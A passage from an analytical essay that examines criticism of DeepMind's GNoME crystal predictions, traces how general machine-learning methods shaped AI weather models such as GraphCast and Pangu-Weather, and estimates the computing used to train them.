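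Disorder is a much more serious problem. One of GNoME's crystals, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium atoms in one set of positions and samarium atoms in another. The two elements form ions with the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over both sets, producing a variant of a structure known since 1960. DFT misses this because it calculates energies at absolute zero, for small repeating units in which every atom has a definite place. At furnace temperatures, entropy favours the random mixture.

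Jakob and colleagues estimated how common the problem is. They trained a neural network on nearly 119,000 measured crystals, 35% of which had different elements sharing a position, and it learned to recognise disorder from the chemical formula with 90% accuracy. Depending on how cautiously they set it, the network predicted disorder in 80% to 84% of the compounds in GNoME's database and in 39% to 47% of those in the Materials Project, leaving out crystals already known from experiments. It also flagged nine of the ten compounds in Cheetham and Seshadri's sample.

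Jakob and colleagues point out that the GNoME estimate is less certain than the network's accuracy suggests, because many of the formulas are unlike anything in its training data. They also note that an ordered model can still give a rough idea of a disordered material's properties. But even if the true figure were 60%, most of the list would describe crystals that nobody is likely to make in the predicted form.

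A recent experiment suggests that the warnings should be taken seriously. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project and two other public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and used X-rays to see what had formed. Only eight of the 34 compounds formed as ordered crystals, either in the predicted structure or in one of slightly higher energy, and three of those eight were already known.

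Jakob's network had given 14 of the 34 a better than even chance of disorder. None of the 14 formed as predicted. Nine formed as disordered versions, although X-ray measurements could not rule out the predicted order for three of those nine. The compounds were not from GNoME's list, so the experiment does not directly measure how many of GNoME's would form, but it does show that databases run by materials scientists have the same weakness.

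The databases also differ on which compounds are stable. Of the 31 compounds that appear in more than one of them, 14 lie below the hull in one and above it in another. One compound of titanium, platinum and germanium is 3.9 meV per atom below the hull in one database and 103.0 meV per atom above it in another. A prediction that a compound lies 10 or 20 meV per atom below the hull is therefore weak evidence of stability by itself.

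### The dispute over duplicates

The argument resumed in December 2025, when *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, 2025) reported calls for the GNoME paper to be retracted. The critics this time were Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues. They had developed a way to compare crystals by the distances between their atoms, and had found entries in GNoME's database that were exact copies of one another. Anosova, who works with Kurlin, counts 1,089 pairs of identical files, 43 sets of three and one set of four, for a total of 2,311 files.

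The copies make up 0.6% of the list. They point to poor checking, and the critics ask how the procedure could produce identical files when it should have moved the atoms at least slightly after every swap. But removing the copies would hardly change the total.

The more damaging claim in Chawla's article is that over 10% of the stable crystals may be near-duplicates of existing ones. That figure depends heavily on what counts as near. In Anosova's figures, 3,457 of GNoME's crystals, or about 1% of the list, are within 0.01 ångströms of one in the Materials Project. At 0.03 ångströms, the count rises to 24,416, or about 6%. The comparison also ignores which elements the atoms are, so GNoME's LiScPdPt matches a known compound of hafnium, indium and copper almost perfectly, though no chemist would call them the same substance. Kurlin, in *Duplicate dilemma*, argues that real crystals of different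 elements always differ at least slightly in their geometry, so a perfect match should arouse suspicion. That seems a good reason to recheck such entries, but it doesn't justify counting them all as copies.

Kurlin's group also criticised other databases. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, who help to run a large archive of measured crystals, replied in *Duplicate Dilemma* in February 2026 that near-duplicates are normal there because different laboratories often measure the same compound. That defence does not apply to GNoME, whose listed discoveries were generated by computer.

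### DeepMind's defence

Google DeepMind responded to Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism in 2024, telling 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper" (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*). It said that some of what they criticised, such as the use of known structures with different elements, was deliberate, and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials.

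Those 736 structures are DeepMind's best evidence, because chemists made them without using GNoME's list and GNoME's starting data did not include them. The method can clearly anticipate real compounds. But 736 is only 0.2% of the list, and it can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other structures chemists have tried and failed to make. Chemists also probably tend to attempt compounds that look sensible to them.

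DeepMind also cited A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab that reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. The Materials Project had predicted the compounds, and GNoME's data served as a second check on their stability. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, the A-Lab team later corrected its paper to 36 successes out of 57, some of them partly disordered. "New" now means only that the compounds were new to the laboratory's prediction software. A-Lab adds little to the case for GNoME.

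### How much did missing expertise matter?

The GNoME team had advice from materials scientists. One of its six authors, Muratahan Aykol, had worked on the Open Quantum Materials Database, an academic counterpart of the Materials Project, and the team had discussed the work with Persson and Gerbrand Ceder. Some of the odd results probably come from deliberate choices rather than ignorance of chemistry.

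To widen the search, the team relaxed several rules of thumb that chemists use. An earlier method for choosing swaps gave a low probability to uncommon elements. Merchant and colleagues changed it to favour novelty, which may explain why GNoME's results include so many actinium compounds. They also stopped requiring electric charges to balance after a partial swap, which may help to explain formulas such as TbSmF₃₀, which Cheetham and Seshadri say "defies all the usual rules of valence". Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high-school students could see something was wrong with another formula, H₂O₁₁. Partial swaps also tend to put similar elements side by side in one crystal, and similar elements are the most likely to mix.

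Relaxing these rules made sense as a way to find compounds that chemists would have overlooked, but the team then published the results as discoveries without using enough chemical knowledge to check them. DFT could not provide that check, because the loop that improved GNoME so quickly compared its predictions with DFT energies. The network therefore learned to match DFT, even for ordered crystals that would become disordered in a furnace. AlphaFold and the weather models learned mostly from data rooted in measurements, and scientists could test them against new proteins and new weather. Those measurements and tests corrected more of the errors, so the models' makers could rely less on specialist judgement at the end.

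Chemical knowledge doesn't guarantee success either. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one group that made 15 of the 16 new compounds it attempted in a single, well-understood chemical family. Another group took a similar approach to sulphides and selenides and made none of the 15 it attempted. Specialists seem to help most where their intuitions are already reliable, which is also where they are least likely to find something surprising.

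Some of the missing knowledge would have been easy to add. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest programming in the fact that yttrium and the 14 rare-earth elements behave much alike, as do zirconium and hafnium. Di Gianluca and colleagues propose keeping only compounds that have a low predicted risk of disorder, lie below the hull and remain stable as their atoms vibrate. Eleven of their 34 compounds passed all three tests. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. The rule would probably do less well on new compounds, since the team derived it from the same experiments, but it needs no new DFT calculations and could be applied to a list like GNoME's.

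## How general machine-learning methods became weather models

All the early AI weather models learned mainly from the same free archive, ERA5, so data can't explain why some did better than others. Their methods differed, and most came from outside meteorology. GraphCast's method began as a way of simulating flags, bending plates and aircraft wings.

### From flags to the atmosphere

To simulate cloth, or the air around a wing, engineers usually cover it with a mesh of points and solve equations that link each point to its neighbours. This is accurate but slow. In *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (2020), Pfaff, Fortunato and two colleagues, all at DeepMind, instead trained a graph neural network on the output of such simulators to imitate them.

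The same basic design worked for a flag in the wind, a cloth touching a ball, a bending plate, water flowing round a cylinder and air flowing round a wing. It ran 10 to 100 times faster than the simulators. One version trained on sequences of 400 steps remained stable for 40,000 steps. The paper contains no weather experiments, but little in the method is specific to cloth or water. The team also published its code and data online.

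Ryan Keisler applied graph networks to the atmosphere. ECMWF's 2025 history, *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, calls Keisler "an individual without affiliation intrigued by the topic". *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) gives the success of Pfaff and colleagues as the main reason for choosing a graph network. Keisler used a single rented GPU (a chip suited to training neural networks) and free software from Google and DeepMind.

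Until then, AI models had been about as good as a physics-based simulation on a very coarse grid of around 200 km, according to *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023), an article by ECMWF staff. The best of them predicted fewer than five quantities. Keisler's model predicted six (temperature, humidity, three components of the wind, and the height at which the air reaches a given pressure) at 13 levels of the atmosphere. That makes 78 numbers, or channels, for each of the 65,160 points on a one-degree grid, or about five million in all, at least 50 times as many as before. Keisler reasoned that conventional forecasts work well because they follow the atmosphere in detail, and that detailed weather over a short time step should be easier to predict than a few coarse quantities.

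### One six-hour step

A latitude–longitude grid crowds its points together near the poles. Keisler's model therefore first transfers the weather data to a mesh of 5,882 points spread almost evenly over the globe, about 330 km apart. For each mesh point, a small neural network encodes the data from the surrounding grid points as 256 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, so they have no fixed physical meaning.

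Next, neighbouring mesh points exchange information in nine rounds of "message passing". Let *v*ᵢ be the numbers held at point *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ those held on the link between *i* and its neighbour *j*. In each round, one small network, *f*, calculates a message for every link, and another, *g*, updates every point from its old state and the sum of the messages that reach it:

*e*ᵢⱼ′ = *f*(*e*ᵢⱼ, *v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

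*v*ᵢ′ = *g*(*v*ᵢ, Σⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ′)

Within a round, the model applies the same *f* and *g* everywhere on Earth, so it learns general rules for how neighbouring regions of air affect each other. Inputs such as latitude, terrain, sunlight and whether a point is land or sea let it account for differences between places.

Finally, the model decodes the result, turning the numbers on the mesh back into weather on the original grid. It produces the change it expects over the next six hours, *Y*ₜ, and adds this to the current weather, *X*ₜ:

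*X*ₜ₊₁ = *X*ₜ + *Y*ₜ

Pfaff and colleagues had used the same rule to simulate flowing water. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps of six hours, each starting from the output of the previous step.

Small errors in one step become part of the input to the next, so they can build up. Keisler dealt with this by training the model on chains of steps, first four at a time, then eight, then twelve, and counting the errors at every step. Keisler also tried three-hour and twelve-hour steps, but both gave worse forecasts. The three-hour steps presumably gave errors twice as many chances to build up, while the twelve-hour steps were presumably harder to predict because the weather changes in more complicated ways over a longer interval.

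In Keisler's experience, one of the most important choices was how to add up errors in quantities as different as temperature and wind. Dividing each error by the typical size of that quantity's change over three hours worked much better than the more usual method, dividing by its overall variability. Training first on a coarser, two-degree grid also improved the final one-degree model, "for reasons we do not understand".

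The finished model had 6.7 million parameters. In tests on 2020 weather, it was generally more accurate than the main US government model, the Global Forecast System, and generally less accurate than ECMWF's, although Keisler describes it as "comparable" to both. Keisler scored all three at a coarse resolution, which is standard practice but leaves out the fine detail that the physics-based models provide. The model's forecasts became smoother the further ahead they went, and after about six days a pattern of hexagons appeared, apparently a side effect of the mesh.

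### What GraphCast changed

GraphCast followed ten months later and uses the same sequence of encoding, message passing and decoding. Three of its authors, Meire Fortunato, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and Peter Battaglia, had written the 2020 simulator paper with Tobias Pfaff. Lam and colleagues cite Keisler's model as a similar approach with promising results, and thank Keisler for advice. DeepMind already knew the method well and might well have applied it to weather without Keisler's example, but Keisler had shown publicly that it worked.

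GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and a quarter-degree grid, with points about 28 km apart at the equator. It predicts 227 numbers at each of about a million points, or 46 times as many numbers as Keisler's model. Its update rule differs only in that the predicted change depends on two past states instead of one:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = *X*ₜ + *Y*(*X*ₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁)

In early experiments, two states gave better forecasts than one, and a third helped too little to justify the extra memory.

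On a finer mesh, each round of messages between neighbouring points carries information a shorter distance. GraphCast's 40,962 mesh points are about 110 km apart, so 16 rounds could carry information only about 1,800 km. Keisler's nine rounds on a coarser mesh covered about 3,000 km.

The team solved this by adding long links. They began with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and divided each triangle into four, six times over. Each division creates a finer mesh, and they kept the links from all seven meshes instead of only the last. The longest links span about 7,000 km, so information can cross an ocean in one round. The long links make up only a quarter of the total, but when the team trained a version without them, it was worse on nearly everything and no longer beat ECMWF at forecasting large-scale pressure patterns in the first five days.

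Keisler had already named a quarter-degree grid as a next step and suggested that graph networks could work at several resolutions at once. Anyone who read the paper could see that direction, but the long links weren't necessarily an obvious invention.

During training, the network adjusts its parameters to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For one example forecast, GraphCast's loss is

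*L* = (1/*TG*) Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *s*ⱼ *w*ⱼ (*x̂*ₜᵢⱼ − *x*ₜᵢⱼ)²

Here *x̂* is the forecast and *x* is the ERA5 value. The sums run over *T* six-hour steps, *G* grid points and all the predicted variables *j*. The factor *a*ᵢ is the area of the grid cell, which keeps the crowded points near the poles from counting too much. The factor *s*ⱼ is one divided by the variance of the variable's six-hour change, and serves the same purpose as Keisler's scaling. The factor *w*ⱼ is the importance the team gave each variable. In the upper air it is proportional to pressure, a proxy for air density, and Lam and colleagues cite Keisler for this too. They trained the model mostly on single steps, then gradually raised *T* to twelve, or three days.

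These weights may partly explain why GraphCast's forecasts were worse than ECMWF's mostly in the stratosphere, since the highest, lowest-pressure levels contributed only 0.66% of the total weight. Excluding the two highest of the 13 tested levels, GraphCast's forecasts were significantly better on 99.7% of targets. But Lam and colleagues say the reasons for its weakness at high altitude are poorly understood.

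### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm is equally likely to be over either of two towns in five days. The wind will be 30 metres per second in the town with the storm and 10 in the other. A forecast that puts the storm over the first town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 in both towns, for a total squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, so its squared error averages 400.

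A forecast of 20 metres per second for both towns is always wrong by 10 in each, so its squared error is 10² + 10² = 200. This is half the error of the other forecast, even though neither town will have winds of 20 metres per second and neither gets a storm warning.

The same thing happens with any uncertain quantity *x*. If the forecast is *c*, the expected squared error is

E[(*x* − *c*)²] = Var(*x*) + (E[*x*] − *c*)²

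The first term is the uncertainty that remains given the weather data available to the model, and no choice of *c* reduces it. The second is zero when *c* is the average of the possible outcomes. Training on squared error therefore pushes the model towards predicting the average of all the weather maps that could follow from the present one, and that average is smoother than any of them.

Training over many steps makes the blurring worse, because uncertainty grows with time. A model that predicts only the next six hours has a narrow range of possible outcomes to average over. Lam and colleagues compared versions of GraphCast trained on one to twelve steps. Those trained on more steps tended to produce blurrier forecasts that were more accurate at long range and less accurate at short range.

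Blurring explained only part of the improvement, however. When the team blurred each version's forecasts by whatever amount most reduced its error, the versions trained on more steps still did better at long range, so they had learned something about how weather develops as well as how to reduce error by blurring.

A physics-based model behaves differently because it calculates one possible future from one starting state. To allow for uncertainty, ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. The ensemble average is smooth and has a low squared error, much like the output of an AI model, but forecasters can still look at the 50 separate forecasts to see how bad a storm might get. They couldn't do this with the first version of GraphCast because it produced only a single forecast.

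### Methods from image recognition and fluid dynamics

AI weather models typically use designs from computer vision, as *ArchesWeatherGen* notes, with additions to suit the atmosphere. A global weather map resembles a photograph in which each pixel has dozens of values instead of three for colour. Graph networks are something of an exception to this borrowing from computer vision.

The main method borrowed from general machine learning was the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and updates each patch using information from all the others. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches. Dividing the quarter-degree grid into patches of eight by eight points gives 16,200 patches, so the network would have to compare about 262 million pairs in every layer.

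FourCastNet, which Pathak and colleagues released a week after Keisler's paper, uses a Fourier transform to avoid these comparisons. Each layer converts the pattern across all the patches into a sum of waves of different lengths, uses a small network to adjust the waves and remove weak ones, and converts the result back into patches. Every wave extends over the whole map, so adjusting one affects distant places at once. For *N* patches, the amount of computation grows as *N* log *N* instead of *N*².

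This method came from research on solving equations such as those of fluid flow. Three of its developers, Zongyi Li, Kamyar Azizzadenesheli and Anima Anandkumar, also co-wrote the FourCastNet paper, which applied the method to weather forecasting.

FourCastNet showed that an AI model could work at ERA5's full resolution, though it followed only 20 variables. In forecasts of up to two days, it did better than ECMWF on some measures of rain, wind and temperature. In a test on Hurricane Michael, which struck Florida in 2018, it predicted the storm's track and strengthening but underestimated the steepest fall in pressure.

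Huawei based Pangu-Weather on the Swin transformer, which Microsoft researchers had designed for images. Swin saves computation by comparing patches only within small windows, then shifting the windows so that information can spread. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe two changes to the network in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*. They treated height as a third dimension, whereas FourCastNet had stacked the levels of the atmosphere like colours in an image. They also let the network learn different settings for different places, because a place on Earth keeps its latitude and terrain, while an object in a photograph can appear anywhere in the frame.

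Huawei also reduced the number of steps by training four separate networks to predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A forecast uses the longest steps that fit, so a 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps. A seven-day forecast needs seven steps, whereas FourCastNet needs 28, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. Pangu-Weather's errors were typically about 10% lower than ECMWF's, equivalent to forecasting 10 to 15 hours further ahead with the same accuracy.

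Bodnar and colleagues took both the network and the training strategy for Microsoft's Aurora from general machine learning. Developers of language models first train a model on a huge, varied collection of text (pretraining), then adapt it to a particular job with less data (fine-tuning). Bodnar and colleagues did the same with atmospheric data. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, Aurora's training data included ERA5 and a NASA reanalysis, as well as European and US forecasts, climate simulations and air-pollution data.

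Aurora's core is another Swin transformer. Its encoder and decoder use the Perceiver, a DeepMind design for handling different kinds of input, so one model can work with datasets that contain different variables. Fine-tuning helps where data are scarce, because the model has already learned how air moves.

Aurora's pretraining minimised absolute error instead of squared error, as *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) notes. Absolute error favours the median of the possible outcomes over the mean, but it still discourages extreme forecasts. Researchers have since built models on Aurora that avoid this problem. *Xaurora* (2026), for example, adapts it to generate several possible forecasts instead of one compromise between them.

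| Model | First public | Borrowed method | Grid spacing | Result against ECMWF's physics-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | February 2022 | Graph network for physics simulation | 1° | Generally less accurate |
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | Vision transformer with Fourier operator | 0.25° | About level for three days, then less accurate |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | Swin transformer | 0.25° | Errors typically 10% lower |
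| GraphCast | December 2022 | Graph network for physics simulation | 0.25° | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 targets |
| Aurora | May 2024 | Swin transformer, with pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.25° and 0.1° | As good or better on 74% of air-pollution targets |

The developers used different years, variables and starting conditions, so the table is not a ranking. DeepMind did compare GraphCast directly with Pangu-Weather, following Huawei's procedure, and GraphCast had lower errors on 99.2% of 252 targets.

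### ECMWF's test of Pangu-Weather

Meteorologists had good reasons to doubt the early results. Blurring a forecast lowers its measured error without making it more useful. The AI models also started from ERA5, whose estimate of the atmosphere at midnight uses observations from as late as nine in the morning, which a forecaster working at midnight doesn't have. Bi and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison of cyclone tracks was "somewhat unfair" to ECMWF for this reason.

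ECMWF installed Pangu-Weather on its own computers and gave it the same starting conditions as its physics-based model. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) checked the forecasts, mainly for the summer of 2022 and the following winter, against ECMWF's later analyses of the atmosphere and thermometer readings from European weather stations.

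Pangu-Weather kept much of its accuracy. In the Northern Hemisphere winter, its forecasts of temperature and large-scale pressure patterns three or more days ahead had errors about as low as those of ECMWF's operational forecast. For roughly the first four days, it did better when started from ECMWF's operational conditions than from the ERA5 data it was trained on. It also did well against weather-station measurements. After a correction for bias, it was better than ECMWF's single forecast at identifying hot summer days six days ahead.

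This result is weaker than Huawei's, since here Pangu-Weather roughly matched ECMWF instead of beating it on everything. Its two-day forecasts of pressure patterns were clearly worse, especially in summer, because errors grew quickly over the central Arctic. But a model with no equations of motion had performed about as well as one of the best physics-based models in the world, under nearly the conditions of daily use.

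The two models tended to make larger errors on the same days. Both made an unusually bad six-day forecast of European weather for 6 February 2023, and their daily errors over the winter had a correlation of 0.54. Some weather is hard to predict by any method, and Pangu-Weather was apparently sensitive to many of the same uncertainties in the starting conditions.

The test also exposed several weaknesses in Pangu-Weather. Its average bias grew almost in proportion to the length of the forecast, while the bias of ECMWF's model levelled off. Pangu-Weather's maps also lacked small-scale detail. On 22 February 2023 the temperature at Sodankylä in northern Finland fell to −29 °C. Pangu-Weather gave an earlier hint of severe cold than ECMWF's model, but both predicted temperatures that were much too high.

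Ben Bouallègue and colleagues expected forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather to become steadily smoother as uncertainty grew, but this did not happen. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) compared the forecasts with the average of ECMWF's ensemble and found that they had too little fine detail in the first hours and too much variation several days ahead. A likely reason is that each of the model's networks was trained to take a single step of at most a day, which rewarded averaging over one day's uncertainty but not over a week's.

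The most serious problem was that Pangu-Weather made tropical cyclones too weak, although it predicted their positions about as well as ECMWF's model. Chantry and colleagues cite Cyclone Freddy in 2023, for which Pangu-Weather placed the centre accurately two days ahead but badly underestimated the winds. They attribute the underestimates to training that rewards low average errors.

Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone intensity less accurately than ECMWF's model, partly because it learned from data on a 28 km grid while ECMWF's model ran at 9 km. But physics-based forecasts on a grid about as coarse as Pangu-Weather's also predicted intensity better, so resolution cannot be the whole explanation.

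Later testing gave little support to Huawei's claim that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than ECMWF's model. Bi and colleagues had reported an average error of 196 km five days ahead, compared with 272 km for ECMWF. When both models started from the same conditions, Pangu-Weather's advantage after two days was slight and not statistically significant. It also missed more storms. Of the cyclones observed in 2018, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found 61 in Pangu-Weather's five-day forecasts and 86 in ECMWF's. Nearly all the difference came from weaker storms, since the counts for those that reached hurricane strength were 33 and 34.

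ECMWF now says that the early AI results "broadly held up", and that ERA5 starting conditions and smoothing explain only part of the improvement in forecasting skill. AI weather models, including ECMWF's own, still tended to underestimate cyclone intensity in 2025.

### How much of the advance came from the companies

Keisler's model is the best evidence that general methods were important. Working alone and outside any institution, Keisler used a published technique, free software and public data to build a model that generally beat the US government's. The work also required some knowledge of the atmosphere, such as how to weight errors by air density, but Keisler could find that in the literature, and a weather institute could have built such a model too.

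Corporate resources were not enough without the right design. FourCastNet had NVIDIA's backing and a much finer grid than Keisler's model, but its forecasts still fell behind ECMWF's after three days. Bi and colleagues credit Pangu-Weather's large lead over FourCastNet mainly to its three-dimensional network and longer time steps.

The companies nevertheless made the advance that mattered most to forecasters. Their models matched or exceeded ECMWF's accuracy instead of only approaching it. GraphCast's long links were a real invention, and without them it would have scored worse than ECMWF's model on one of the most closely watched measures. DeepMind's testing was also unusually thorough. The team chose starting times that gave GraphCast and ECMWF's model equally recent observations, which removed much of the unfairness in earlier comparisons.

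The explanations based on general methods and on companies also overlap, because AI companies paid for much of the general research. DeepMind developed the graph simulator and the Perceiver, Google researchers the vision transformer, and Microsoft researchers the Swin transformer. The main exception is Fourier operators, which came from a group centred on the California Institute of Technology. Because the companies published their research, Keisler benefited a good deal from it without ever working with them on weather.

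By early 2022, almost anyone could therefore apply the methods, though inventing them had depended heavily on a few large laboratories. Keisler still could not easily work at GraphCast's scale. He described his model as the best that could be achieved within a limited "time and compute budget", and left the quarter-degree grid for later.

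## How much computing the systems needed

Keisler stopped at a one-degree grid for lack of time and computing, which fits the common explanation that the companies led because only they could afford the chips. Each team's paper reports the hardware and duration of the final training run, which sets the finished model's parameters, so this explanation can be checked.

### The final training runs

The table gives the computing used in these runs in device-days (one chip working for one day). The V100 and A100 are NVIDIA GPUs from 2017 and 2020, and TPUs are Google's AI chips. The last column is a rough estimate, worked out below.

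| System | Hardware | Duration | Device-days | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 1 A100 | 5.5 days | 5.5 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FourCastNet | 64 A100s | About 16 hours | 43 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Aurora (pretraining only) | 32 A100s | About 2.5 weeks | 560 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaFold 2 (one network) | 64 TPU v3 chips | About 11 days | 704 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 chips | About 4 weeks | 896 | 6 × 10²¹ |
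| Pangu-Weather (all four networks) | 192 V100s | 16 days each | 12,288 | 4 × 10²² |

The AlphaFold 2 figure needs some adjustment because Jumper and colleagues trained six networks. They used the first, a preliminary network, to predict the structures of 355,993 proteins, then added the confident predictions to the training data for the five final networks. If all six took the full 11 days, the total was about 4,200 chip-days.

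Keisler paid about $370, or $2.80 for each hour of GPU time. At that price, FourCastNet's training would cost about $2,900 and Aurora's pretraining about $38,000. Pangu-Weather was trained on older chips, V100s. *FourCastNeXt* (2024), which describes a cheaper way to train FourCastNet, counts one A100 as equal to three V100s, and on that basis training Pangu-Weather's four networks would cost about $275,000. Spending that much on one experiment would strain the budget of a single university group but not that of a national weather service.

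### From device-days to operations

Device-days count an old chip and a new one as equals. To compare models trained on different hardware, researchers count the arithmetic operations in the training run instead. Developers often don't publish this number, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes, so outsiders have to work it out. The usual formula is

operations = devices × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

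Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always less than one, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Take Aurora. Bodnar and colleagues pretrained it on 32 A100s for about 17.5 days, or 1.51 million seconds. FourCastNet supplies the peak speed. In a second paper on it, *FourCastNet: Accelerating Global High-Resolution Weather Forecasting*, Kurth and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 3,808 A100s and reached 140.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which was 11.9% of the peak. One A100 therefore peaks at about 3.11 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%,

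32 × (3.11 × 10¹⁴) × (1.51 × 10⁶) × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10²¹

This estimate assumes 30% utilisation, which is a guess. FourCastNet's 11.9% would give 1.8 × 10²¹, and 100% would give 1.5 × 10²². The other estimates in the table use the same 30% and the chipmakers' published peak speeds, so any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

An error of that size makes little difference to the comparison with general AI. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 110,000 times the estimate for Aurora, and would still be 33,000 times as much if Aurora's chips had run at full capacity throughout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already have roughly doubled the record, at nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

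Some of this gap exists because the systems were built at different times. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. That was roughly 140 times as much as one AlphaFold 2 network, but only about eight times as much as Pangu-Weather, which was a fairly big project for its time.

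### What public institutions already owned

Public laboratories had machines that could have handled any of these runs. Summit, a supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2018, had 27,648 V100s. If the work could have been split across all of them without loss, Summit would have finished Pangu-Weather's training in under 11 hours. On the same assumption, it would have trained the six AlphaFold 2 networks in less than four hours, because the V100 and the TPU v3 have nearly the same peak speed.

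Kurth and colleagues ran FourCastNet on two public machines, Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and JUWELS Booster at Germany's Jülich research centre, as well as on NVIDIA's own Selene. Training took 67.4 minutes on 3,072 of JUWELS Booster's GPUs.

Using so many GPUs mainly made training faster. It finished about 14 times sooner than the 16-hour run on 64 GPUs but used more than three times as many GPU-hours. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports the same pattern when FourCastNet was retrained on different numbers of chips, and recommends using few of them. A group with a small cluster could therefore have trained FourCastNet quite efficiently if it was willing to wait longer.

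Weather centres had plenty of computing too. Pathak and colleagues estimated that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as one ten-day ensemble forecast with ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF runs such an ensemble twice a day.

However, most of ECMWF's computing power was the wrong kind for training AI models. Its supercomputer in Bologna, which came into service in October 2022, has about a million ordinary processor cores and very few GPUs because it was built to solve physical equations. ECMWF could still have rented GPUs. A training run like Pangu-Weather's would have cost $275,000, well under 1% of the supercomputer contract, which was worth more than €80 million.

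### The trials before the final run

A defender of the computing explanation can accept these figures but reply that they leave out most of the computing used. Nobody knows the right design in advance, so a team tries many networks, most of which disappoint, and the paper reports the training time only for the one that worked. Developers of general AI do work this way. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explains that a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm before committing to a long run, and the article describes companies using a lot of their total computing for such experiments.

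Let *F* be the computing for the final run and *Tᵢ* the computing for trial *i*. With *n* trials, the total is

*C* = *F* + Σᵢ *Tᵢ*

If each trial uses a fraction *f* of the final run, this becomes

*C* = *F* × (1 + *nf*)

So the answer depends on the product of the number of trials and their size. For Aurora's 560 device-days, at the price Keisler paid, the totals are:

| Number of trials | Each trial 1% of the final run | Each trial 10% of the final run |
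|---|---|---|
| 10 | 616 device-days, $41,000 | 1,120 device-days, $75,000 |
| 100 | 1,120 device-days, $75,000 | 6,160 device-days, $414,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,160 device-days, $414,000 | 56,560 device-days, $3.8 million |

A university group with eight A100s would need ten weeks for the final run alone. Adding a hundred trials, each using 10% of the final run's computing, would bring the total to over two years, and adding a thousand would bring it to 19 years. The same thousand trials would take a company team with 500 GPUs less than four months. The reply is therefore strong for a project that needs hundreds of fairly large trials, but weak for one that can learn what it needs from small ones.

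Keisler's whole model took 5.5 device-days to train, almost exactly 1% of Aurora's pretraining, so experiments of the size shown in the table's middle column can produce useful results. A thousand runs of that size would have cost about $370,000. A weather institute could have afforded them and learned much about network designs, time steps and ways of weighting errors.

Small trials can miss problems that appear at full size. GraphCast's long links solved a problem that comes with a fine mesh, and a team working only on coarse ones might never have noticed it. Memory is another such problem. Pathak and colleagues calculated that processing a single example at ERA5's full resolution would take about 10 GB for FourCastNet but 83 GB for an image-recognition network from earlier weather research, more than the 80 GB on the largest A100.

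Huawei's team probably ran few large trials. Bi and colleagues write that training took too much computing for them to test their design choices exhaustively, and that they believe better settings exist. They used fewer layers than the standard Swin transformer to save time and memory. They expected more accurate forecasts from a network given several past states of the atmosphere, but didn't have the computing resources to try it. They also stopped training while the networks were still improving. On their cluster of 192 GPUs, 100 full-length trials would have taken more than four years.

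Work on weather forecasting gives some evidence against the view that companies won by trying everything. Huawei's team ran short of computing, even though it worked for a large cloud provider, and still produced one of the first models to rival ECMWF's. Pathak and colleagues at NVIDIA also seem to have kept their search short. They rejected convolutional networks, the usual choice in earlier weather models, partly because of "preliminary non-exhaustive experiments".

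DeepMind's papers show more experimentation. Lam and colleagues trained several versions of GraphCast for comparison. Jumper and colleagues retrained AlphaFold 2 with various components removed, and trained the standard version three times from different random starting points to tell real effects from luck. The AlphaFold team also tried and discarded other designs along the way. If the team ran the equivalent of 1,000 trials, each using 10% of the computing of a 704-chip-day run, the total would be about 71,000 chip-days, or three years on the 64 chips that trained one network. The number of trials is an assumption, but it seems more reasonable for AlphaFold than for Pangu-Weather.

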